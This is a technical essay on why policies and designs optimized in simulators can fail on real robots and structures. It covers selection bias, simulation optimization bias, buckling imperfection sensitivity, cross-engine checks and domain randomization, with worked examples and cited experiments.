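| Policy | Original simulator (m/s) | Corrected simulator (m/s) | Real robot (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Exploit |
| B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Real improvement, overstated |
| C | 1.0 | Falls | Falls | Plain failure |
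| D | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Works for the wrong reason |

Policy B loses some speed but keeps most of its advantage. Minitaur's gallop seems to be an example, since it was only a little slower on the robot than in simulation.

Policy D is harder to judge. The simulator may give the floor too much friction but leave out the soft rubber soles that give the real robot extra grip. These errors would roughly cancel, so correcting only the friction would make the prediction worse. D is not an exploit, because its advantage is real. But its simulated score is poor evidence that it will keep working, because a change of soles could make it slip.

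The jumping policy from Fey and colleagues' uncorrected simulator lost its advantage on the robot. Running that policy in their corrected simulator would test whether the advantage came from the actuator error.

### Selection bias among equal designs

Koos and co-workers proposed in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena, according to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues. There is a simple statistical reason to expect this.

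Suppose an engineer simulates 100 designs that are all equally good. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single score is biased, but the engineer picks the highest one, and its average error is

E[max] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density of an error x for one design, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller. The factor n is there because any of the n designs could win.

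*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the average distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The distribution is symmetric about zero, so the highest draw averages half of this, or about 2.5.

If all the designs really walk at 1.00 m/s and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the winner's simulated speed averages 1.13 m/s. On the robot, it walks at 1.00 m/s like the others. The winner counts as an exploit because its advantage comes entirely from error, even though its motion may look ordinary.

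A wider search increases the bias, but slowly. The winner's average error is 1.5 with 10 designs, 2.5 with 100 and about 4.9 with a million.

Errors in a simulator are rarely independent. An error that raises every score equally does not change which design wins. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all the designs, selecting the best of 100 overrates the winner by 1.25 relative to the rest, half as much as before. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, also find an upward bias when all the candidates share the same test data.

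Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the effect in business decisions. They also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures for this case contained an error, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) fixed:

| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Average overrating of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
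|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had given an overrating of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the bias fades more slowly than it first appeared to. It still becomes small when the options are clearly different.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to simulators with uncertain parameters. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a policy and ξ for the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. Nature draws ξ from a known distribution, and J(θ, ξ) is the policy's score for those parameters. The goal is the policy with the best average score over the whole distribution:

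J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

An optimizer can't run infinitely many simulators, so it samples n sets of parameters and maximizes the average over those:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

For any policy chosen in advance, this estimate is correct on average. The proof that it becomes too optimistic after optimization takes three steps:

1. In any sample, the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy: max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ).
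2. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ).
3. This holds for every θ, including the policy that is truly best, so E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max J.

Muratore and colleagues call the difference E[max Ĵₙ] − max J the simulation optimization bias. They derive the result from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The inequality applies because the maximum is a convex function.

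For example, suppose two simulators are equally likely. Policy A scores 10 in one and 0 in the other, and policy B does the reverse. An optimizer that samples a single simulator always finds a policy that scores 10, but no policy averages more than 5 across both, so the bias is 5. The bias would be zero if one policy were best in both simulators.

On average, the bias never grows as the sample gets larger. The average over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one simulator. A single policy's score on the full sample therefore can't exceed the mean of the best scores possible when a separate policy is chosen for each smaller average.

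The idea predates robot learning. Muratore and colleagues credit it to Hobbs and Hepenstal, who proved in 1989 that errors in the estimated coefficients make the results of linear optimization too optimistic.

### The catapult on two planets

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult. A passenger is about to be shot straight up from either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and wants to fly as low as possible on average. The only choice is the catapult's spring setting θ. The energy in the spring, ½k(θ − x)², becomes height energy mgh, so the flight reaches

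h = k(θ − x)²/(2mg)

The passenger's mass m is 1 kg. On Mars, gravity g is 3.71 m/s², the spring stiffness k is 1000 N/m and the offset x is 0.5 m. On Venus, these values are 8.87 m/s², 3000 N/m and 1.5 m. The probability of being on Venus is 0.7. A setting of 0.5 m would give no flight on Mars, and 1.5 m would give none on Venus, so the best choice is a compromise of 1.245 m, which gives an average height of 30.1 m.

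The optimizer doesn't know the probability. It draws 30 planets at random and chooses the best setting for that sample. Working through the formula for three possible samples gives:

| Planets in the sample | Chosen setting (m) | Average height in the sample (m) | True average height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Venus, 12 Mars | 1.153 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| 21 Venus, 9 Mars | 1.245 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| 24 Venus, 6 Mars | 1.334 | 22.5 | 31.4 |

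The first and last samples are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Their predicted heights average 28.8 m, which is better than any setting can achieve, while their true heights average 31.4 m. An individual prediction can still be too pessimistic, as in the first row.

Over all samples of 30, Muratore and colleagues calculate a simulation optimization bias of 0.911 m, the distance between the average predicted height and the best achievable height. Because the chosen setting is not quite the best one, the real flight is on average about 0.9 m higher than the best achievable height, and so about 1.8 m higher than the simulation predicts.

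Each of these flights conserves energy exactly, so an invariant check would not detect the error. The error is in how often each planet appears in the sample.

### Two balancing machines

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Some policies, trained in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials on the real Ball-Balancer and none of 10 on the real Cart-Pole. Policies trained on many randomly varied simulators succeeded in most cases.

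The researchers suspect that a wrong value for viscous friction, which grows with speed, caused the Ball-Balancer failures. On the Cart-Pole, the gap between simulation and reality was larger for every policy. They attribute this to effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear.

The experiment shows that training on a single simulator can produce policies that do not transfer. To establish that these policies exploited a simulator error, the researchers would also have to show that they beat the ones that did transfer in the original simulator and lost that lead once the error was corrected.

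The mathematical result has a more basic limit. It assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real system. The catapult formula, for instance, leaves out air resistance, so a real flight through Venus's very dense atmosphere would be lower than predicted. Since the passenger wants a low flight, the simulation could be too pessimistic, and no number of samples from the same formula would reveal it.

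### One simulator with a fixed error

Engineers often work with one simulator whose errors are fixed. In that case, no average over random simulators applies, but we can write the simulated score as

J_sim(θ) = J_real(θ) + e(θ)

where e(θ) is the error in the score of policy θ. The optimizer climbs the sum. At a smooth peak, the slope of the real score and the slope of the error cancel, so unless the error is flat there, the optimizer has moved away from the best real policy. It has given up some real performance in return for a larger error in its favour.

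Suppose the real score falls away from its peak as −½aθ² and the simulator's error adds bθ. The simulated score then peaks at θ = b/a, where it is b²/(2a) higher than at θ = 0, while the real score is lower by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the simulated improvement and the real loss are both 0.02. Doubling b to 0.4 quadruples both. A flatter real peak also increases the loss, because the optimizer moves further before the real score falls as fast as the error grows.

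The real loss also has an upper limit. Let θ_s be the best policy in simulation and θ_r the best in reality. Since θ_s scores at least as well as θ_r in simulation,

J_real(θ_r) − J_real(θ_s) ≤ e(θ_s) − e(θ_r)

The real performance lost by choosing the policy that scores best in the simulator, instead of the one that performs best in reality, can't exceed the difference between the simulator's errors on the two policies. An error that is the same for every policy doesn't change which one is chosen, however large the error is.

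### Structures that depend on perfect geometry

Structural engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. A slender column buckles when it suddenly bends sideways under load. If the column is a truss, a framework of thin bars, it can buckle as a whole or a single bar can buckle between its joints. If one kind of buckling happens at a lower load than the other, a designer can move material to the weaker part. For a perfectly straight column, this leads to a design in which both kinds happen at the same load.

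*Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004) reviews what happens to such designs when the geometry is slightly imperfect. Overall buckling and bar buckling are each insensitive to small imperfections, but their interaction makes a truss column sensitive, especially when their critical loads coincide. As the column starts to bow, the bars on the inside of the curve carry more compression and their own small bends grow. This weakens the column and lets it bow further. Van der Neut, Koiter, and Thompson and Hunt developed early theories of this interaction.

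Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, observe that designing for maximum stiffness or minimum stress often produces slender parts that tend to buckle at the same load. They use a standard approximation for the load λ near buckling:

λ = λ₁(1 − Δ/ξ + αξ + βξ²)

Here λ₁ is the buckling load of the perfect structure, Δ is the size of the imperfection and ξ is the amount of buckling. The coefficients α and β describe how the load changes as buckling develops. If α is negative and β is small enough to ignore, the highest load the structure can carry is

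λ_max = λ₁(1 − 2√(|α|Δ))

With α = −1, an imperfection of 0.0025 reduces the strength by 10%, and one of 0.01 reduces it by 20%. Because the loss grows with the square root of the imperfection, it rises fastest when the imperfection is smallest, so even careful manufacturing can leave a substantial loss. The model of the perfect structure would still pass an invariant check, because all forces balance and the stored energy is correct for the assumed shape.

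The test for an exploit applies here too. Suppose a balanced design carries 100 kN in the perfect model and an unbalanced one carries 90 kN. If imperfections reduce these loads to 80 and 84 kN, the balanced design is an exploit. If the reduced loads are 80 and 75 kN, the balanced design is still the better choice, although the perfect model overstates its strength. Byskov notes that the balanced design may remain the best. The review also reports that early analyses of truss columns exaggerated the interaction because they ignored the continuity of the long bars across the joints.

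Imperfections can greatly weaken thin shells. *A numerical study on the buckling of near-perfect spherical shells* (2024) cites experiments in which real shells buckled at as little as 20% of the theoretical load. But Byskov treats spherical and long cylindrical shells separately, because their sensitivity to imperfections comes from their shape rather than from optimization.

Designing for imperfections can lower a structure's average buckling load. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) optimized a dome-shaped truss with random errors in its geometry. A design that also limited variation in the buckling load had a 35% lower average and a 51% lower standard deviation than the design with the highest average. If safety depends on the load three standard deviations below the average, the less variable design is better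 only if the other design's standard deviation is more than about 23% of its average.

### When optimized policies transfer anyway

Optimized policies often work well on real machines. Hwangbo and colleagues' fast policy for ANYmal, for example, ran almost as fast on the robot as in simulation. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe Jakobi's optimistic 1997 hypothesis that if a controller evolves to work reliably in a simulation, it will transfer to reality, however inaccurate the simulation is. The hypothesis depends heavily on what "reliably" means. Jakobi's earlier work had added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors so that a controller could not depend on their exact behaviour.

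Many successful transfers from simulation to real robots, including those with ANYmal and Minitaur, came only after engineers had corrected the simulator. These successes do not show that optimization is harmless when large errors remain.

The selection calculation helps to explain both outcomes. Suppose the 100 designs differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of s, while the errors still have a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the winner's average true advantage over a typical design and its average overrating are

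true advantage = 2.51s²/√(1 + s²)

overrating = 2.51/√(1 + s²)

When s is 3, the winner is truly better by 7.1 and overrated by only 0.8. When s is 0.3, it is truly better by 0.2 and overrated by 2.4. Early in a search, some simulated robots fall while others walk, so real differences decide which candidates survive. Later, the remaining candidates are all good, so errors matter more. This fits the jumping experiment by Fey and colleagues, in which policies from the uncorrected simulator worked until further training pushed for maximum height.

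More search can also uncover rare errors. If one candidate in a thousand triggers a large error in its favour, a random search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to. An optimizer that moves towards higher scores may find one after trying far fewer candidates, so the absence of large errors in small searches is limited evidence about large ones.

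Some errors do no harm because they don't affect the task. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note that the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no effect on how it rolls, whereas the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it. In the simulated tests by Muratore, Gienger and Peters, changing the radius of a small motor gear made no noticeable difference between policies.

An error can also work against a policy. If the simulated floor is too slippery, the optimizer may avoid fast turns that the real robot could manage. The resulting policy is slower than necessary, but it gains no false advantage.

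A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors matter. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied controllers that plan with a learned model of the system. They trained 1,000 models of a cart-pole and found no clear relation between a model's accuracy across the full range of states and the reward its controller earned. A model can be inaccurate in states the controller never reaches and still support good control.

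They then adjusted one accurate model to make its controller fail. Changing only the last layer of the neural network, about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly. This shows that a small error in the wrong place can greatly worsen control without lowering the model's measured accuracy. Because they searched for a harmful change, the result does not show how often such errors arise by chance.

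## Checks that need no measurement of the real system

Real tests take time and can damage the machine, so engineers also look for simulator errors by comparing simulations with each other. They can shorten the time step, change the solver, run the policy in a second engine, vary the parameters or compare several models. Some of these checks expose errors that satisfy every conservation law. But each check changes only part of the simulation and cannot expose errors in the rest.

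### Shorter time steps and other solvers

A simulation's result should settle as the time step shrinks. For the sliding puck, the integrator described earlier gives a stopping distance of

d = v²/(2μg) − vΔt/2

With the optimizer's launch speed and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the simulated puck stops after 0.981 m with a 16 ms time step, 0.995 m with a 4 ms step and 0.999 m with a 1 ms step. The results approach 1 m, but the real puck slides 1.5 m. Shortening the time step removes the 2 cm numerical error but not the 50 cm error from the friction coefficient.

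Erez, Tassa and Todorov turned this idea into a general test in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015). They divided a simulator's departures from reality into integration errors and model errors, and measured only the integration errors. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 ms, then simulated short pieces of the same motion with steps of up to 32 ms and measured how far the bodies strayed from the first run. The pieces had to be short because two trajectories of a nearly chaotic system can separate widely even when both are physically correct.

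The study used each engine as its own reference, so an engine with the wrong physics could still do well. For example, the versions of PhysX and Havok in the study left out Coriolis forces. Without them, a single simulated body spinning freely keeps the same axis and speed of rotation, whereas a real body of uneven shape usually wobbles. Shortening the time step would not restore the wobble. An energy check would also miss the error, because the body's kinetic energy stays constant, but a check on angular momentum would catch it.

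Le Lidec and colleagues ran a similar test on a cube dragged across a floor. The cone model was the most sensitive to the time step because it leaves a gap under sliding bodies, so reducing the step can expose this flaw. With RaiSim's model, the energy hardly changed with the time step, even though that model loses too little energy during sliding. In Acosta and colleagues' cube tosses, smaller time steps did not improve the predictions.

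Changing the solver can expose a different numerical error. Contact solvers work by repeated approximation and may stop before they reach the answer. When Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, solvers that handle one contact at a time failed to converge, while several that handle all the contacts together converged. If two solvers for the same equations disagree, the cause is numerical unless the equations have several solutions, as they do for the phone that lands on two corners. Zhou and colleagues investigated the can that flew out of its basket by rerunning the simulation with one solver parameter changed.

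### Running the policy in a second engine

A second engine may use a different contact law as well as a different solver, so it can reveal a policy that depends on one engine's rule, such as the rule for a three-ball collision. If the policy fails in the second engine, the engineer knows that the difference between the engines matters, but not which engine is right.

Numerical errors can make engines look more different than they are. Erez and colleagues simulated a robot hand holding a capsule while the arm swung, and looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept its grip. That limit was 1/32 ms in Bullet, 1/4 ms in ODE, 2 ms in PhysX and 16 ms in MuJoCo, their own engine. At a step of 1 ms, Bullet and ODE would drop the capsule and the other two would hold it. All four held it when the steps were short enough, so numerical error caused the disagreement.

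Wang and colleagues include real measurements in their comparison, so readers can check whether engines that agree are also accurate. The first two rows below give the simulated value divided by the measured one, so 1 is ideal. The other rows give the position or shape error divided by the amount a single real trial typically deviates from the average.

| Test | Isaac Sim | Newton | Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
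| Pendulum period | 1.10 | 1.09 | 2.47 |
| Momentum passed along a Newton's cradle | 0.20 | 0.26 | No valid run |
| Bouncing ball | 15.6 | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Sheared foam block | 26.1 | 26.6 | 15.3 |
| Falling wedges and pyramids | 1.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Flung cloth | 128 | 9.3 | 8.5 |

Isaac Sim and Newton give pendulum periods within about 1% of each other, but both are about 10% too long. Both engines also transfer far too little momentum in the cradle.

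The foam results are more surprising because the two engines use different methods. Isaac Sim divides the foam into small elements, while Newton represents it as particles that interact through a grid. In all four foam tests, their errors were within 5% of each other and at least ten times as large as the variation between real trials. Similar errors do not prove that the two engines simulated the same motion. If they did, a majority vote would have rejected Genesis, which was the most accurate engine in three of the four tests.

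The last two rows show large disagreements on identical scenes. Wang and colleagues ran the rigid-body and cloth tests at a single rate of 180 steps per second, so some of the disagreement may be numerical error.

### Errors that every model shares

The limits of comparing engines follow from simple algebra. Suppose engine i predicts a quantity with an error of s + dᵢ, where s is common to all the engines and dᵢ is specific to that engine. The difference between two predictions is

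(s + d₁) − (s + d₂) = d₁ − d₂

The shared error s cancels, however large it is.

For example, *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Simulation Environments for Rigid Body Systems* (Shao, Dahmen and Roßmann, 2025) models the boom of a forestry crane in four programs. The boom has 21 parts and 27 joints that form nine closed loops, which give the solver redundant constraints. Two of the programs remove these constraints automatically, one requires the user to remove them, and one tolerates small violations. Despite these differences, all four programs gave largely the same forces at the joint between the main arm and the base.

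This is good evidence that the treatment of the loops did not distort the forces. But all four programs used the same masses and treated every part as rigid. If the real boom bends enough to change the forces, all four could be wrong by a similar amount.

Robot benchmarks share assumptions too. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system for simulating industrial robot work, compares its contact model with those of seven existing benchmarks. All seven run on either MuJoCo or PhysX and compute contact forces at points instead of over areas. Its comparison of motor models includes three of the seven, none of which tracks a motor's internal state, such as its current or temperature. Moving a policy between those three would therefore not reveal that the policy relies on motors that never heat up.

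An ensemble, a set of models that each predict the same motion, has the same weakness. If ten puck simulators use friction coefficients between 0.28 and 0.32, their predicted stopping distances range from 0.94 to 1.07 m. The real distance is 1.5 m, so the narrow spread does not show that the predictions are accurate. Adding more simulators with coefficients in that range would not help.

### Varying the parameters

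Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when a parameter changes. For the puck, small relative changes in launch speed and friction alter the stopping distance by approximately

δd/d = 2(δv/v) − δμ/μ

A 1% increase in speed increases the distance by about 2%, and a 1% increase in friction reduces it by about 1%. The distance does not depend on the puck's mass, so weighing the puck more accurately would not improve the prediction.

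The analysis identifies which parameters matter but not their true values. Its result also depends on the task. The kettle's mass hardly affected a slow lift but would matter in a throw.

Varying one parameter at a time can miss dangerous combinations. The cart with a delayed brake is stable if the product of its gain, brake strength and delay is below 1.57. With a gain of 50 per second, a brake strength of 1 and a delay of 20 ms, the product is 1.0. Increasing either the brake strength or the delay by 30% raises it to 1.3, and the cart stays stable. Increasing both by 30% raises it to 1.69, and the cart becomes unstable.

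An engineer can only run this test if the model includes a delay, since without one every combination looks stable.

### When a simpler simulator transfers better

Adding the missing physics to a simulator does not always improve transfer to the real world. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building without a map. Once a second, the policy used a depth camera and the robot's position relative to the goal to choose a forward, sideways and turning speed.

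They trained policies at two levels of simulation detail. The dynamic simulation converted each command into joint torques and calculated the robot's motion and contacts 240 times a second. The kinematic simulation moved the robot to where the commanded speed would take it, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision. The kinematic version calculated no forces, so it would fail a momentum check whenever the robot started or stopped.

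The study covered three robot models and two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Truong and colleagues then tested policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby that was not in the training data. Each type of policy made 15 runs, three on each of five routes averaging 10 m.

| Training | Success in simulated lobby | Success in real lobby | Commands per real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 107.9 |
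| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | About two thirds | 76.8 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26.4 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that kinematic training is faster. With the smaller A1 robot, it covered about 500 million steps in three days, while dynamic training covered 50 million in seven. The second is that the dynamic policies overfit to inaccurate simulated physics. Dynamic A1 policies trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of dynamic tests there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the Bullet engine.

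The experiment does not separate these explanations, because the dynamic policies were trained less than the kinematic ones. Training both types for the same number of steps would help show how much of the difference came from the physics.

The result also does not show that the dynamic policies exploited an error. The simulated leg controller could become unstable at high speeds where the real one did not. This error only made the policies too cautious, and it was part of the reason they tended to choose low speeds.

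The simpler simulator worked because Spot already had a good walking controller from its manufacturer, so the policy had to learn only where to go. Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that can be divided this way. They say that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers still requires detailed physics.

Real measurements also helped. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added similar random errors to the kinematic training. The new policies also succeeded in every real run, and their path-efficiency score rose from about 83% to 88 or 89%.

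### A detailed simulator without hardware tests

Holiday Robotics instead adds detail to its simulator, which spreads contact pressure over an area and models the motors' current, temperature and internal friction. These additions address several of the idealizations and omissions described earlier, but they introduce new parameters that need realistic values.

One test twists a simulated fingertip against a flat surface. The torque that resists the twist is μNr, where N is the normal force and r is the average distance of the contact pressure from the axis. In a separate calculation, the team found r from the same pressure law using a much finer grid. The simulator's values were within about 0.5% of these results.

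In another test, the simulator pressed and released the fingertip. The energy lost in each cycle was 10.8% higher than the pressure and damping laws predict. With a time step of 0.1 ms, the excess in the fastest cycle fell to 0.4%, which confirmed that its cause was numerical.

Both tests are verification, not validation. The fingertip's stiffness was an assumed value, not one fitted to a real pad.

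The team also compared its solver with MuJoCo's on a task in which the robot lifts its own battery. Both used the same collision detection, starting state and joint commands. The robot lifted the battery in all 20 trials with the team's solver and in 1 of 40 with MuJoCo's. Each solver's own results stayed nearly the same at time steps from 1/240 to 1/1920 of a second, so shortening the time step alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

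This comparison does not show which solver is more realistic. The contact laws differed, and the team had tuned the grasp with its own solver, which may have favoured that solver. Holiday Robotics states that it has not compared any of its results with measurements from a physical robot. It has also not measured which physical details change the ranking of policies.

### Choosing what to measure first

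Internal tests are most useful before an engineer fits a simulator to real data. If the result still changes with the time step or the solver's accuracy, a fitted friction coefficient may compensate for the numerical error and become wrong when those settings change. Refining the simulation until the result stops changing, before fitting, removes this source of error.

Disagreement between engines can suggest an experiment. If two engines predict the same running motion until the first landing, the landing is a good place to start measuring. Holiday Robotics proposes a similar use for automated judges that decide whether a robot has completed its task. Judges can share errors, so their agreement does not prove them right, but people can concentrate on labelling the runs where the judges disagree.

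The engineer should consider both how sensitive the result is to each parameter and how uncertain that parameter is. Suppose the puck's launch speed is known to within 1% and its friction coefficient to within 30%. The stopping distance is twice as sensitive to speed as to friction, but speed contributes an uncertainty of only about 2%, compared with roughly 30% from friction, so the engineer should measure the friction first.

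## Training over a range of simulated physics

Engineers cannot measure every uncertain physical quantity in advance, such as the friction of a floor the robot has yet to walk on. So they often train one policy across many versions of the simulator, each with different physics. Roboticists call this domain randomization.

### How domain randomization works

The engineer first decides which parameters to vary and over what ranges. Training then repeats four steps:

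1. Draw a random value for each parameter, such as friction, mass or motor delay.
2. Run the policy for one episode in a simulator with those values.
3. Do this many times and average the scores.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average.

The optimizer therefore maximizes E[J(θ, ξ)], the average score of policy θ over parameters ξ. With too few samples, this average suffers from the simulation optimization bias described earlier. According to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, most methods keep ξ fixed during an episode, although no rigorous theory supports the choice. One practical reason is that resizing stacked cubes during an episode would make them overlap or leave gaps between them.

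Averaging removes many exploits that depend on one exact parameter value. Suppose a trick raises the score by g in a fraction p of the simulated versions and lowers it by l in the rest. The optimizer keeps the trick only if

pg > (1 − p)l

If the trick works in 5% of versions, its gain there has to be more than 19 times its loss elsewhere.

The sliding puck example shows the effect of the range. Suppose a launch scores its speed if the puck stops within 1 m and zero otherwise, and every friction coefficient in the range is equally likely. The real coefficient is 0.2.

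| Friction in training | Launch with the best average score (m/s) | Stopping distance on the real floor (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 2.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | 1.72 | 0.75 |

Training over the narrow range shrinks the exploit but does not remove it, because the real floor is more slippery than any floor in training. The wider range includes the real floor's friction, and the resulting launch works, though it is 13% slower than the fastest launch the real floor allows.

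In 2017, Peng and co-workers gave an early demonstration of training with randomly varied dynamics. As Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe it, Peng's team trained a policy entirely in simulation to push an object to a target with a robotic arm. The policy performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, starting from random positions, and it tolerated significant calibration errors. It was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Memory helps because the policy can use the object's response to adapt its next push, whereas a policy without memory has to find one compromise for all the simulated dynamics.

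### The coverage condition

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe what randomized parameters can and cannot imitate. They start from the equation of motion with standard parameter values, which the subscript 0 marks here. Changing the parameters changes each term by some amount Δ. Moving all the changes to the right-hand side gives

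M₀q̈ + C₀ + G₀ + τ_contact,0 = τ_input + τ_DR

τ_DR = Δτ_motor − (ΔM q̈ + ΔC + ΔG + Δτ_contact)

Here q̈ is the joint acceleration, M the inertia, C the centrifugal and Coriolis terms, G gravity and τ_input the torque the controller commands. (Cha and colleagues print Δτ_motor with a minus sign, but their definitions give it a plus sign.) A robot simulated with altered parameters moves exactly as it would with the standard parameters and an extra torque τ_DR at its joints.

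Holding a 2 kg link horizontal, for example, takes 4.9 N·m of torque if its centre of mass is 0.25 m from the joint. A 2.4 kg link with the same centre of mass takes 5.9 N·m. In the standard model, the added mass is equivalent to an extra 1 N·m pulling the link down.

Each set of parameters p gives one rule for the extra torque in every state, and the whole range of parameters gives a family of such rules, F_DR. The difference between the standard simulator and the real robot is also a rule of this kind, τ_gap. Cha and colleagues' condition for successful transfer is

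τ_gap ∈ F_DR

A single set of parameters has to reproduce the real discrepancy in all the states that matter. For example, a spring might pull a joint back towards an angle q₀ with torque −k(q − q₀). Random damping adds a torque −cq̇, which is zero whenever the joint is still. The spring still exerts a torque when the joint is at rest away from q₀, so no damping coefficient can reproduce its effect.

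The condition works better as a guide to when transfer is likely than as a requirement, which is how Cha and colleagues present it. A policy may still work when the real physics falls slightly outside the simulated family. Coverage also does not guarantee success, because a policy that performs well on average can still fail for some parameters within the range.

The mathematical results also depend on the range of simulators including the real system. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) treats the real system as one of a family of simulators. If the family is finite or sufficiently smooth, the score lost in a run of H steps can grow more slowly than H, so the average loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. But *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a cart-pole, notes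 that all the bounds known to its authors assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

### Errors that every version shares

If all the simulators share an error, neither comparing them nor training across them will expose or remove it. Averaging the score across versions may largely cancel errors found in only one version, but it does not reduce the shared error, which the optimizer can still exploit.

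For example, an engineer simulating the cart with a delayed brake could vary the brake's strength between 0.5 and 1.5 times its standard value but leave the delay out of the model. A higher gain would stop the cart sooner in every version, so the search would keep raising the gain past the point where the real cart becomes unstable. If the engineer also varied the delay between 0 and 30 ms, any gain above 35 per second would make the cart unstable in some versions, and high gains would start to lower the average score.

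### Random torques that depend on the state

Many of the missing effects listed earlier have no parameter to vary. Cha and colleagues therefore leave most of the simulator's parameters alone and add random torques directly. A small neural network calculates the torques from the robot's state:

τ_φ(s) = σ_lim × tanh(network(s))

The network has two hidden layers of 32 units. The program draws its weights φ at random at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the end, and training never adjusts them. The same state therefore always produces the same torque within an episode, as it would with a real spring or a sticky gear. Each new set of weights gives a different rule for the torque, so the policy trains on thousands of rules.

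The limit σ_lim is 50 N·m for each joint and 80 N for forces on the robot's body. The network has no constant terms, so zero input gives zero torque. This reflects an assumption that the simulator is most accurate when the robot is still, unpowered, off the ground and in its default posture. Only half of the simulated robots receive the torques, because the policy also has to learn a proper gait.

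These networks can represent many effects that ordinary parameters cannot, but their family has boundaries too:

- The torques never exceed the chosen limits.
- They depend on the present state and the last command, so they cannot represent a motor that heats up over several minutes.
- They change the forces on the model's existing joints. A leg that bends also puts the foot in a different place, and a rigid model has no variable for that.
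- A torque cannot imitate a faulty sensor reading.

Random weights also make some rules much more likely than others, so the policy may almost never train on anything resembling a particular discrepancy, even if the family includes it.

### Tests on the TOCABI humanoid

Cha and colleagues tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. Its 100:1 gears make the torque at each joint hard to predict. They compared three ways of training:

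- Domain randomization varied friction, link masses, motor inertia and motor strength, among other parameters. Masses and friction ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times their standard values.
- Extended random force injection (ERFI) added random forces and varied motor strength by up to 20%.
- The new method added the state-dependent torques.

All three also varied the control delay by up to 10 ms. Cha and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and ran the main tests in another, MuJoCo. They trained each method from three random starts and commanded a forward speed of 0.8 m/s. The table gives average speeds in m/s.

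| Test condition | Domain randomization | ERFI | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard parameters | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the training range | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Added joint springs | 0.00; two of three policies fell | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | All fell within 6 s | 0.31; two of three fell | 0.47; none fell |

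The springs had a stiffness of 250 N·m per radian and pulled each joint towards its starting angle. At 0.2 radians from that angle, a spring exerts 50 N·m, which equals the largest random torque possible in training. The new policies kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed, so they had some tolerance for forces beyond their training range. However, the springs are not a realistic model of flexible gears, because they resist any movement away from one posture, while a flexible gear lets the joint lag behind its motor.

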